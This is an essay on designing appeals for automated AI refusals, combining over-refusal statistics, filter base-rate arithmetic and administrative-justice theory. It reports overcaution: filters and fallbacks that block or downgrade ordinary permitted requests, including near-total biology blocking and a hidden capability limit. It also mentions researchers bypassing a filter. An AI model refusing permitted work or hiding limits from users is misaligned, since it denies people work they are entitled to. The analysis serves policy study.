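# Designing appeals for automated AI refusals at scale

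## Automated refusals and how they go wrong

The companies behind AI services such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini train their models to refuse some requests and run separate software that blocks others. A program makes each decision, usually within seconds, without an employee reading the request first. Because these services handle so many requests, even a small error rate means that a great many people are refused something harmless.

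An appeal lets the person affected by a decision ask for a second one from someone with the power to change the first. Courts, benefit offices and health insurers have run appeals for generations, but AI companies are at an earlier stage. Most of the appeals processes they have built, and most of the appeal figures they publish, concern account closures, which are much more serious than the refusal of a single request.

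### The forms of refusal

A refusal is any automated decision not to give a user what they asked for. In the most familiar form, the model replies with a short explanation that it can't help. The user knows the model has refused and can add context or rephrase the request, and sometimes the model then answers.

A filter, by contrast, is a separate classifier, usually a smaller AI system, that screens requests and answers and can stop them whatever the main model would have done. Anthropic says in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that its checks run over everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and material from connected apps, so text the user never typed can set off a block.

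Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, has a softer form of refusal. Its filters look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. At launch, when a filter flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic argued that this is better than refusing outright, and for many questions it surely is. But it is still a refusal, because the user asked for Fable's answer and got a lesser one. The conversation also stays on the weaker model until the user switches it back, and the filter may then flag the same old message again. Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, still works this way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus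 5.

How much of this a user can see depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, users see a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. Developers who use the API, the interface for building Claude into other products, get no fallback unless they set one up. Without a fallback, the request stops and the response includes a reason and a category, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. The developer decides whether to share that reason with customers.

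Fable 5 also launched with a hidden limit. Anthropic reduced the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier AI models and did not notify users. A day after the launch, Willison (2026) drew attention to the relevant passage in the system card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. By 11 June, Anthropic had revised the card and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* includes one developer's reply that "making the fallback visible matters more than the safeguard itself", since testers could now sort results by the model that had produced them. Visibility also matters for appeals, because users can't contest a refusal they don't know about.

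Anthropic restricts some capabilities to people it has vetted. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the filters lifted, and only approved organisations can use it. Everyone else will find an application form only if they look for one.

Finally, an account ban shuts a person out of the whole service. Anthropic's listed grounds include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location, so some bans have nothing to do with what the user asked. Banned users find out when they log in. A ban may follow from a pattern of refused requests, but it is a separate decision based on separate evidence, so figures on refusals are a poor guide to bans, and vice versa.

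### What counts as a mistake

A refusal is wrongful when the provider's written policy, correctly applied, allows the request. Engineers call this a false positive. A false negative is a forbidden request that gets through.

Filters let some harmful requests through and flag some harmless ones, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. An example came three weeks after the Fable launch. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite the filters, and Anthropic trained a new filter to block it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

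Some of these errors are deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to trigger on some requests that it believes are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In the extreme case, biology, Anthropic chose to launch with almost all queries blocked. It acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management, research and labs, told Fortune (2026) at launch that Anthropic expected some benign requests to trigger the safeguards.

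Anthropic is not entirely consistent about whether blocks inside the margin are mistakes. Its posts from the summer call them false positives, but its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, defines false positives as uses the filter "is not intended to block", and a margin block is in one sense intended. The written policy provides a clearer test. A patient who asks what a lab result means has asked for nothing on Anthropic's list of restricted topics, so the refusal is wrongful even if an engineer set the threshold there on purpose. But Anthropic means to block much dual-use work (work that could serve medicine or weapons) for unvetted users. Refusing a virologist's dual-use question may therefore apply the rule correctly, however innocent the virologist is, in which case the virologist's complaint is about the rule itself.

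An appeal will find the error if a reviewer compares the patient's request with the policy, but not if an engineer only checks whether the filter ran as designed.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

A filter's false positive rate and its wrongful share sound alike but can differ enormously. The false positive rate is the share of allowable requests that the filter blocks. The wrongful share is the proportion of all refusals that are wrongful. It equals 100% minus precision, which is the share of blocked requests that should have been blocked.

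Take a service with 100 million requests, of which 0.1% break the rules. Its filter catches 90% of the violations and wrongly blocks only 0.2% of everything else. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.)

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that violate the policy | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Requests that the policy allows | 199,800 | 99,700,200 | 99,900,000 |
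| All requests | 289,800 | 99,710,200 | 100,000,000 |

Of the 289,800 blocks, 199,800 (69%) are wrongful, even though only 2 of every 1,000 allowed requests are blocked. Wrongful blocks outnumber correct ones because there are 999 allowed requests for each violation.

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that violate the policy, *r* the share of violations the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

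wrongful share = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]

The wrongful share of refusals depends heavily on the base rate, *p*, which the filter's designers do not control. With the same filter, the share drops to 18% if 1% of requests are violations and rises to 96% if 0.01% are. To reduce it to 10% in the original example, the designers would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.2% to about 0.01% without catching any fewer violations.

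A company can truthfully report that its filter almost never stops an innocent user even when most of the people it stops are innocent. An appeal system deals only with people who were stopped, so the relevant figure is the share of those people who were stopped wrongly, which companies don't usually publish.

### What the published figures measure

Researchers first measured excessive refusal with purpose-built tests. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A typical safe prompt is a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process, and a model that refuses it is reacting to the word "kill". OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts. They used language models to turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded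 alarming.

AI companies now run their own tests and report over-refusal, the share of benign prompts that a model declines. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 gives rates of 0.08% for that model and 0.05% for its predecessor, a difference well within the margin of error. The Fable 5 card gives figures for benign prompts on sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic (2026) added narrower tests of newer models to its Transparency Hub that autumn.

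| Model | Benign prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sensitive subjects, 16 policy areas | 0.40% on the API, 0.91% on claude.ai |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | 0.35% on the API, 0.49% on claude.ai |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same | 0.01% on the API, 0.49% on claude.ai |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nutrition, body image, recovery from eating disorders | None |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 300 legitimate election requests | 0.33% |
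| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 permitted security tasks, ten runs each | 1.1% |

These rates are low, and some are based on very few cases, since 0.33% of 300 requests is a single request. They also vary with the setting. Fable 5 refused about fifty times as often on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing instructions, as it did on the bare API. Rates rise when the test prompts are close to what is forbidden. For example, the older Haiku 4.5 failed to help with 11.3% of the permitted security tasks. There is a trade-off between the two errors here as well. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more.

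In Anthropic's early data on real use, Fable 5's filters fired in just under 5% of sessions. That is far above 0.01%, but both figures can be right.

For one thing, they count different events. The benign-prompt test records whether the model declined to engage, while the session figure records every time a filter fired, rightly or wrongly, so it isn't a false positive rate. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* makes the same point and notes that the true false positive rate could be above or below 5%. A session also holds many requests. If a filter fired independently on 0.2% of requests, about 4% of sessions with 20 requests would include at least one block.

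Each test prompt is also a single message that someone has already judged benign, while real sessions run long and include files, code, search results and earlier messages, any of which can trigger a block. Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling researcher in the Gates Foundation's global health division, reported that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on the first turn of nearly every coding session on his account, even when the input was "Hello". No set of single benign prompts would have caught this problem, though one account is weak evidence of the overall rate.

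Refusal rates also vary by subject, so the average over all users can be far below the rate a biologist sees. A test that spreads its prompts over 16 policy areas will hide a filter that blocks nearly everything in one of them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found in June that Fable 5 fell back on roughly 8% of the firm's tasks, mostly science questions, while Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

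Later announcements report how much interventions fell, but not how often they still occur. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Neither figure comes with a baseline rate or a description of the requests it covers.

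If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on comparable traffic, then at least 85 of every 100 fallbacks under the launch filter hit requests that Anthropic let through two months later. Some of those may be requests the later filter should have blocked, and the launch filter was broad by design. Even so, as a rough estimate, the drop suggests that the share of wrongful fallbacks for that one filter was somewhat above the 69% in the invented example.

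Anthropic evidently has better data than this. It says on its help page that, as of September 2026, false positive rates were lowest for the biology, distillation and frontier-development filters, but it does not give the rates. It uses this ranking to justify charging for requests that those filters stop before any answer begins, so a user whom the biology filter stops by mistake pays for the refusal.

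### What a user can do today

At Anthropic, the quickest remedies for a blocked message are workarounds. A user can edit the message and try again, accept an answer from the weaker model that automatically takes over, or turn off automatic switching so that a block pauses the conversation. People whose professional work repeatedly triggers the filters can apply for verified access.

A user who thinks the filter was wrong can press "Send feedback". Anthropic says that such reports help it narrow the filters, and it keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default, partly to find false positives. The feedback is useful to the company and perhaps to later users, but Anthropic does not promise the user who sends it a reply or a new decision on the request.

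The one sign of a more formal process came in June, when Anthropic made its hidden limit visible and its developer account also pointed API customers to an appeal form for requests that a safeguard had stopped. The link led to the company's general appeals page, which has no such form. The page offers a form for banned accounts, a review button for organisations that Anthropic has put on hold, and an email address for users who dispute a warning. It also carries a warning of longer waits than normal. The appeal figures that Anthropic publishes are for appeals against bans.

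OpenAI and Google likewise offer a thumbs-down button under an answer and a way to appeal a disabled account, but they don't promise a ruling on feedback sent with the button. Public data are also limited. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for child-safety reports (126,597 in the first half of 2026) and government demands for user data. It links to longer reports under the EU's Digital Services Act but itself has no figures for refusals, bans or appeals.

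Microsoft has the most detailed procedure for handling single errors, and it is for developers. It tells customers of Azure, its cloud service, who suspect a false positive to first check the flagged text against the published harm categories, then try different severity settings or write a custom category. If that fails, they can send the support team a file with the content, its context, the reason the filter gave and an argument for why the filter was wrong. This comes close to an appeal, but the developer files it, and the person whose request was blocked in the developer's product has no part in it.

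## Choosing what an appeal is for

Microsoft's procedure exists only to find out whether a filter misread a piece of text. Appeals can also get people help that the standard rules don't provide, or give them a chance to argue their side before someone impartial. Each purpose calls for a different reviewer and different evidence, so a company should choose the purpose of its appeals before it designs anything else.

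Scholars of public administration have argued over this choice for forty years. Most of them start from *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), the law professor Jerry Mashaw's study of how the US Social Security Administration decides disability claims. Mashaw noticed that the agency's critics disagreed about what it should be trying to achieve. He sorted their views into three models of administrative justice, by which he meant the features of a decision process that supply "arguments for the acceptability of its decisions". (These models have nothing to do with AI models.)

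### Mashaw's three models

Under bureaucratic rationality, a claim is a question of fact. Legislators have already decided who deserves a benefit, and officials only have to find out whether a claimant qualifies. The goal is to do this accurately and at the lowest cost. Halliday and Scott, in *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice*, explain that individual discretion undermines accuracy and consistency, so low-level officials work from detailed rules. A good appeal is an internal review, in which another official rechecks the facts and the rule.

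Professional treatment is modeled on medicine. Its goal is to meet the claimant's needs. A doctor or another expert gets to know the case and decides using judgment that Mashaw thought "as much art as science". The expert may revise the decision whenever the claimant's condition changes or a treatment fails. A claimant who is unhappy with the decision asks for a second opinion.

The moral judgment model comes from the courts. The decision-maker, like a judge, settles the facts and also decides whose interests should prevail, which can depend on what is reasonable or who is responsible. Claimants have come to assert a right, so a good appeal gives them a hearing before an independent tribunal, with a full and equal chance to present their case and answer the case against them.

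Mashaw found all three attractive but thought that, in practice, each tends to "drive the characteristics of the others from the field". Rules strict enough to make thousands of officials decide alike leave a doctor little room to adapt to a patient. A doctor committed to the patient can't also be a neutral judge between the patient and the taxpayer. Hearings use money the agency could spend on getting more first decisions right, and judges who weigh each case afresh will reach less uniform results.

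Agencies combine the models, usually in sequence. Kagan (2006), in *The Organization of Administrative Justice Systems*, describes how front-line staff in the US disability programme apply detailed rules to a written file, and a claimant who appeals can then speak in person, often with a lawyer. The two stages worked poorly together. Greenberg (1984), a judge who heard these appeals, reported in a hostile review, *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice*, that some judges overturned 10% of the denials before them and others 90%. Greenberg concluded that the judges were plainly not applying the same standards as the staff below them.

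Mashaw favored bureaucratic rationality and preferred internal quality control to individual hearings. Greenberg called his book "a paean to the unleashed bureaucracy" and wanted open hearings whose published rulings would bind the staff who made the first decisions.

The review also gives a cynical account of the appeals' real purpose. Taxpayers wanted strict rules, but the angry claimants who had been rejected were voters too. The agency could satisfy both groups by refusing strictly at first and then paying a large share of those who appealed. This cost little because the less aggrieved claimants gave up. "Program consistency suffered, but everyone went home happy," Greenberg wrote. An AI company could drift into the same arrangement if it kept its filters broad and quietly made exceptions for the users who complained longest. It would get fewer complaints while its filters kept making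 the same errors.

### Adler's additions and the critics

Michael Adler, a scholar at the University of Edinburgh, thought the three existing models no longer covered how governments worked, so in 2003 he added three more. Under the managerial model, public managers run their departments freely but must meet published performance targets. Under the consumerist model, the agency promises a standard of service, often in a customer charter, and responds to complaints. Under the market model, citizens choose among competing providers and leave the ones they dislike.

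Adler also matched each of the six models with a typical remedy. *Thought Styles on Administrative Justice Systems* (Arvind, Halliday and Stirton, 2024) sets out these pairings. The right-hand column below adds the nearest equivalent for an AI refusal.

| Model | Adler's remedy | Nearest equivalent for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic rationality | Internal review | A reviewer rechecks the request against the policy |
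| Professional treatment | Second opinion, or complaint to a professional body | A specialist looks at what the user is trying to do |
| Moral judgment | Appeal to a court or tribunal | Someone outside the filter team hears the user's argument |
| Managerial | Publicity | The company publishes its wrongful share |
| Consumerist | Voice or compensation | The company must answer complaints, or refunds the request |
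| Market | Leaving, or a private lawsuit | The user switches to a competitor |

Critics doubted that Adler had found new ways of making decisions. Halliday and Scott point out that a doctor whose patients fill in satisfaction surveys still decides by applying medical expertise. They found no distinctive decision process in managerialism, and thought the consumerist and market models were nearly the same, because the official and the citizen bargain in both. They also saw no reason to expect Mashaw's list to be complete, because he drew it from complaints about one programme at one time. Kagan, for instance, adds negotiation, in which an official and a citizen work informally towards a settlement.

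In *Thinking about Administrative Justice*, a 2019 post on his blog Administrative Law Matters, the legal scholar Paul Daly argues that Mashaw's three models are hard to improve on for front-line decisions, the purpose they were built for. He argues that Adler's additions mostly concern what happens afterwards, when an agency handles complaints or manages its staff. Arvind and colleagues largely agree but count this in Adler's favour. In their reading, Adler was describing whole systems, including remedies, because the people who design a system and the people who use it may disagree about what makes a decision acceptable. An appeal is a remedy, so someone designing one needs Adler's wider view.

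Margaret Doyle and Nick O'Brien make a criticism that matters more for AI. In *Reimagining Administrative Justice* (2019), they object that Mashaw's models all assume a single official handling a single case. *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models*, Daly's reply, argues that Mashaw was interpreting the institutions of his day, and that nothing in the models prevents officials from investigating more actively or managers from fixing wider faults. That is fair to Mashaw. But a filter tends to repeat its mistake whenever someone sends a similar request, while a tired or careless official makes scattered ones. If a reviewer only releases one blocked question, the filter will probably block the next person who asks it. An appeal that looks only at the single case therefore misses a bigger chance to prevent errors in an AI company than it did in a disability office.

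### One blocked question, three appeals

Suppose a student revising for a toxicology exam asks an AI service why one antidote to pesticide poisoning works only if doctors give it early. Some pesticides act on the body the same way nerve agents do, so the question resembles a dangerous one, and a filter blocks it. The company's written policy allows textbook toxicology and forbids help with making or using poisons.

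A company that followed bureaucratic rationality would build a "review this" button. A reviewer would see the blocked text, the surrounding conversation and the policy, and decide only whether the policy allows the request. The student's identity and the exam wouldn't matter. The policy would have to be precise enough for two reviewers to reach the same answer. In this case the reviewer would release the question and record an error.

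Such reviews take fairly little staff time. In the previous section's invented example, a filter blocked 289,800 of 100 million requests. If users appealed 1% of those blocks and each review took five minutes (both figures are also invented), the reviews would take about 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's work.

But suppose the student then asks which poisons are hardest to treat. Textbooks cover this, but the answer could also help a poisoner, and the policy may forbid giving it to people the company hasn't vetted. The reviewer would correctly uphold the block. The student would have no way to argue that the rule is too broad, or that a future toxicologist has a good reason to ask.

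Under professional treatment, a toxicologist would review the appeal and try to work out what the student needs to learn. The toxicologist might answer the second question in general terms, or approve the account for more detailed work once the university confirms the student's enrolment. Anthropic's verified access is a version of this, though users have to seek it out.

Specialists are scarce, and the company would have to collect and check personal information. At half an hour per appeal, the same caseload would take about 36 weeks, although one approval could prevent many later appeals. This approach also works badly for a self-taught student with no university to vouch for them. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers because one explains themselves better, and one of them may be lying. A reviewer who focuses mainly on the student's needs may give too little weight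 to the people a poisoner could hurt.

Under moral judgment, the company would treat the block as a dispute between the student's interest in learning and the public's interest in safety. The company would tell the student which rule applied and invite a reply. A safety staff member would argue for the block, and someone outside the filter team would decide and give written reasons. Only this version lets the student challenge the rule itself, as the virologist in the previous section would want to do.

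It is also by far the slowest. At two hours a case, one person would need almost three years to hear the same appeals, and the student's exam would be long over. The hearing would also be lopsided, because the people the rule protects don't know they have a stake in it, and only the company can speak for them. Other students the filter blocked would gain nothing from the ruling unless the company changed the filter.

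For single refusals, bureaucratic rationality is the sensible default, because the loss is usually small and a reviewer can often settle the matter from the text alone. The company can reserve its specialists for people whose work keeps triggering the filters, and its hearings for account bans and disputes about a rule that affects many users. The disability programme used a similar sequence, and this one could go wrong in the same way. To prevent that, reviewers at every stage have to apply the same written policy. When a hearing changes the policy, the company has to pass the change on to the first reviewers and the filter, much as Greenberg wanted published rulings to bind the disability agency's staff.

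### How far the comparison with benefits holds

Most of the differences between a refusal and a denied benefit weaken the case for an elaborate appeal. The law entitles a qualified claimant to a disability benefit, but a user generally has no legal right to an answer from a private company's chatbot. The user can often rephrase the question or ask a competitor's chatbot. A refusal usually delays the user by a few minutes, while a denied claim can leave someone without an income.

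The two decisions also protect different people, since an agency that grants a claim by mistake loses public money, while a company that releases a dangerous answer by mistake may get a stranger hurt. Evidence is also harder to provide when appealing an AI refusal, because a student can't prove that they won't misuse what they learn, whereas a claimant can send in medical records.

The main reply to all this is that benefits themselves became a legal right because people had already come to depend on them. By the 1960s, as Greenberg tells it, US social programmes had created a class of people who depended on officials they were powerless to influence. Legally, what these people received was a privilege. A group of scholars at Yale, including Charles Reich, argued that it should count as a kind of property, which the government could not take away without letting the recipient hear the case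 and answer it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to welfare payments. Justice Hugo Black dissented, regarding the payments as a gratuity.

Some users of AI are starting to depend on it in a similar way. A programmer or researcher may have built their working day around one service, and has no more influence over its filters than a claimant had over the welfare office. One change to a filter can also affect more people than any single official could. Switching to a competitor works well enough for a casual user, but it helps less if someone's files and tools are all in one place, or if every good model refuses their question. It may not help a customer of a product built on the API, who may not know which company's filter stopped the request.

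The law can impose such duties on private employers too. European data-protection law restricts certain fully automated decisions, including some by private employers, and gives people a qualified right to human intervention and to contest the outcome (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*).

US courts usually justify hearings as a way to make decisions more accurate, and in the Supreme Court's *Eldridge* test they weigh the errors a procedure would prevent against its cost. Mashaw later came to see accuracy as a stand-in for something more basic. *Due Process in the Administrative State* (Cass, 1986), a review of Mashaw's 1985 book of the same name, traces his argument to self-respect. On this view, nobody should be subject to another person's arbitrary will, and consistent rules that people can understand help to prevent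 that. Mashaw admitted that he had no formula for how much process this requires, and Cass thought his attempt to build a general theory on this idea was the least successful part of the book.

The argument is about state power and applies only partly to companies. Users have formally agreed to a company's terms, though few people read them and nobody negotiates them. A company's scale and its users' dependence on it do create duties like a government agency's, but mainly when a decision seriously harms the user, such as a ban or a filter that blocks someone's work week after week. For a single trivial refusal, the company probably owes the user little more than a quick and honest recheck.

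### The value of being heard

If appeals serve only to correct errors, people should value them more when errors are common. Wang and colleagues tested this in summer 2026 with 1,919 American job seekers. The setting was AI hiring, where software can reject an application before anyone reads it.

In their conjoint experiment, each participant saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather have judge them. The researchers varied six features of the systems at random and independently, so that they could estimate how much each feature changed a system's chance of being chosen. The error rate, defined as the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejects, was 10%, 20% or 30%. The decider was the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants the AI had screened, or a human whom the AI advised. The other four features were either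 present or absent: an explanation, the option of a human evaluation from the start, an appeal (worded for participants as "human re-review after rejection") and an independent audit for bias.

| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| Involving a human in the decision | +27.2 |
| Adding an appeal | +15.6 |
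| Adding the option of a human from the start | +12.9 |
| Adding an explanation | +12.8 |
| Adding an independent bias audit | +6.8 |

Participants clearly wanted an appeal, but they wanted it just as much when the system made few mistakes as when it made many. The effect of an appeal changed by 0.1 percentage points between the lowest and highest error rates. If people valued an appeal for correcting errors, its value should have risen sharply, because a qualified applicant's chance of needing one triples over that range.

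Failing to find a change is weak evidence that there wasn't one, so the researchers decided beforehand to count any change within 5 points either way as negligible. The 90% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to +2.2, well inside that limit. The changes for the bias audit and the option of a human from the start were also negligible by this test. The change for human involvement could not be shown to be negligible, but its estimated value fell as errors rose, the opposite of what the error-correction view predicts.

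One explanation is that people value an appeal partly because it treats them as worth listening to. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Lind, Kanfer and Earley that supports this. People in that study judged a procedure fairer when they could speak, even if they spoke too late to change the decision. Wang and colleagues' own result for explanations also supports it, since an explanation doesn't reverse a decision.

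*Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit* (Tomlinson, Cichocka and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in a survey of 1,514 current and recent claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. Individualised treatment, which covered whether officials listened, understood the claimant's situation and let the claimant have a say, best predicted whether people thought the system was just, with a coefficient of 0.37. Efficiency, which included prompt replies, came next at 0.23, followed by dignity and neutrality at 0.18 each and ease of use at 0.09. The pattern held whether or not people thought they were getting the benefits they were due. But these are correlations between attitudes in one survey, and the researchers warn that individualised treatment may have come out strongest partly because they measured it with the most questions.

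The hiring result has other possible explanations. Participants didn't know how well the appeal worked. They may have suspected that a company with a 30% error rate would run a poor appeal, which could have cancelled out the greater need for one. Or they may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. The choices were also hypothetical, and appealing took no time or effort.

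The experiment differs from AI refusals in other ways that may limit how far its result applies. A job matters far more than most blocked questions, so being heard is probably worth less to someone appealing a refusal. The lowest error rate in the experiment was 10%, while AI companies report refusing well under 1% of benign prompts in most of their tests, and appeals might be less valuable when errors are that rare. Cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% was also worth almost twice as much as adding an appeal, so offering appeals doesn't justify keeping an inaccurate filter.

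Still, the experiment is a problem for any company that justifies appeals only as a way to correct errors. Such a company would have good reason to close its appeals channel once the filter became accurate enough, or once it found a cheaper way to catch mistakes, such as internal audits. Users might well object in either case. In the experiment, people valued an outside audit less than half as much as an appeal they could use themselves.

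The opposite danger is that a company reads this research and offers a form that nobody answers, hoping users will feel better for having filled it in. The experiment doesn't support that, because participants were choosing a promise that a human would look again. If an appeal is meant to let people be heard, users who lose should at least get a prompt reply that addresses what they wrote and tells them which rule applied.

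## Deciding which refusals can be appealed and what users are told

Some refusals don't warrant even a five-minute recheck, while some account bans warrant far more. American courts have matched procedures to stakes in this way since 1970, when the Supreme Court began deciding how much of a hearing the government must give people before it stops their benefits. The rulings bind public agencies, not AI companies, but a company can use the same reasoning.

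### Goldberg and Eldridge

*Goldberg v. Kelly* gave welfare recipients the right to a hearing before their payments stopped. The agency had to give them timely notice of its reasons. Recipients could confront hostile witnesses, argue their case in person and bring a lawyer. An impartial official had to base the decision only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and give reasons. The Court required all this in advance because welfare recipients have barely enough to live on, and a mistaken cut-off could take away "the very means by which to live while he waits".

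Six years later, the Court refused to extend that right to disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a back strain. In 1972 a state agency collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively found his disability over. Eldridge replied that the agency already had enough evidence to show that he was disabled. The agency stopped his payments, and he sued for a *Goldberg* hearing. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

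1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would probably help
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take

All three factors counted against Eldridge. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), which reprints the opinion, stresses that disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so losing them usually does less damage than losing welfare. The Court conceded that the damage could still be serious, since people whose benefits were cut off waited more than a year for a ruling after a hearing. On the second factor, it thought a hearing would add little because most cases depended on doctors' written reports, and recipients could already see their files and answer in writing. Welfare cases more often depended on whether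 a witness was telling the truth. On cost, the Court reasoned that hearings and interim payments to people later found ineligible would use up money meant for people who qualified.

The Court gave no formula, but a rough version of its comparison is that an extra step is worth adding when

*e* × *L* > *C* + *H*

Here *e* is the chance that the step corrects a wrongful decision, *L* is what the person loses if that decision stands, *C* is the cost of the step, and *H* is the expected harm from decisions the step reverses by mistake. *H* is mostly wasted money for a disability office, but it includes injuries to strangers for an AI company.

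If one successful appeal leads engineers to fix the filter, *L* should also include the losses of everyone else the filter would have wrongly blocked for the same reason.

### Four cases

Suppose a user asks for a rude limerick for a friend's birthday and the model declines. If a five-minute human review costs $4 and half of such reviews find an error, a review is justified only if the limerick is worth more than $8 to the user. (The figures here and below are invented.) The user can rephrase the request for free. The company could also add a button that sends the request and the written policy to a fresh copy of the model, which would cost very little and wouldn't require a person to read the appeal.

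Downgrading a coding session is more disruptive. If a filter flags an error log while a programmer is fixing a payment system, and a weaker model takes over for the rest of the conversation, the programmer may lose an afternoon. A reviewer who replies the next morning is too late to help. But the session contains nearly all the relevant information, so a slower, more accurate classifier could check all of it and decide within seconds. If it clears the session, the stronger model should return, and the same log shouldn't trigger the filter again. If the blocks continue, a person should step in.

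An instant second check can also release dangerous requests. Suppose it clears 80% of wrongful blocks but mistakenly clears 5% of correct ones. In the earlier example of 289,800 blocks, if every blocked user asked for a check, it would release 159,840 harmless requests and 4,500 violations. That may be a good trade for routine coding, but it would be a terrible one if the 4,500 included serious help with biological weapons. People with bad intentions will also try more often than ordinary users, so the company should limit the number of checks.

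So a working scientist with a blocked biology question should get a slower remedy, in which a reviewer trained in biology checks the question against the policy, ideally within a day. If the policy allows anyone to have the answer, the reviewer should release it. If the policy reserves the answer for vetted users, the reviewer should uphold the block and direct the scientist to verified access. A persuasive account of the research shouldn't be enough, because a liar could write one too. An employer's confirmation is better evidence and, like the medical reports in Eldridge, can be assessed without a hearing.

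In the fourth case, the company closes a small firm's account overnight, which takes the firm's product offline. The dispute may depend on facts that a transcript can't settle, such as whether someone stole the firm's access key or whether one of its customers sent the forbidden requests. Such questions are closer to the credibility questions in *Goldberg*. The firm should get a summary of the evidence, a chance to answer it in writing and in conversation, and a written decision from someone who didn't impose the ban. At the same hourly rate as before, a two-hour review costs $96. If one appeal in ten succeeds and the ban costs the firm $2,000 a day, the expected gain per appeal is $200 for each day the review takes off a wrongful ban.

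The company can often send the firm its tentative findings and let it respond before closing the account, as the agency did with Eldridge. When the company has good reason to fear immediate harm, it should suspend the account and hold the review within days.

### Criticisms of the test

Justice William Brennan, who dissented in *Eldridge* with Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought it speculative to assume that disabled workers could manage without their benefits. Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were sleeping in one bed. The majority had focused on the typical recipient because it held that procedures should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

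Sorting refusals by type carries the same risk. A downgrade that delays most programmers by an hour could make a freelancer lose a contract. An appeal form could ask users what depends on the answer so that urgent cases can be handled first, although everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

The factors also have no common unit, so the result depends heavily on who weighs them. The Court admitted that nobody could predict how many more hearings the opposite ruling would cause, and it gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who ran the programme. An AI company would weigh its own costs against its users' losses, usually with no court to check the result. It should at least publish which decisions get which kind of review, and why.

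Finally, the test leaves out self-respect, which Mashaw came to emphasise. Self-respect is a reason to tell even the limerick writer honestly what happened.

### What to tell the user

To contest a refusal, a user needs to know that it happened, roughly why, and which rule the company applied. The letter to Eldridge said that his diabetes was under control and that his back no longer severely limited his movement, so he could reply that his back trouble was arthritis, not a strain. If the letter had said only "you no longer qualify", he would not have known what to dispute.

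Detailed reasons also help people who are trying to get around a filter, because each one is feedback on an attempt.

| What the user learns | How it helps an appeal | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as with a hidden downgrade | It doesn't | Very little |
| That the system blocked the request | The user can ask for a recheck | Whether that attempt worked |
| The general category, such as biology | The user can point out a misreading | Which filter stopped the attempt |
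| The written rule | The user can argue that the rule allows the request | Almost nothing more, if the rule is already public |
| The message or file that triggered the block | The user can explain or remove it | Where to make changes |
| The trigger words or the filter's score | The user can dispute the exact reading | How close the attempt came |

Users should be told which rule led to a refusal, but not how the filter detected a violation. Companies publish their rules, so quoting one tells an attacker little, and an honest user can compare it with the request. Scores and trigger words reveal how the filter works. They would help a few honest users but would help a persistent attacker much more, so only reviewers and auditors should see them.

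It is harder to decide whether the notice should name the message or file that triggered the refusal. In a long coding session, that may be the only useful detail. A company could name the source for most subjects but give only the category and the rule for the most dangerous ones. Vetted users could get more detail.

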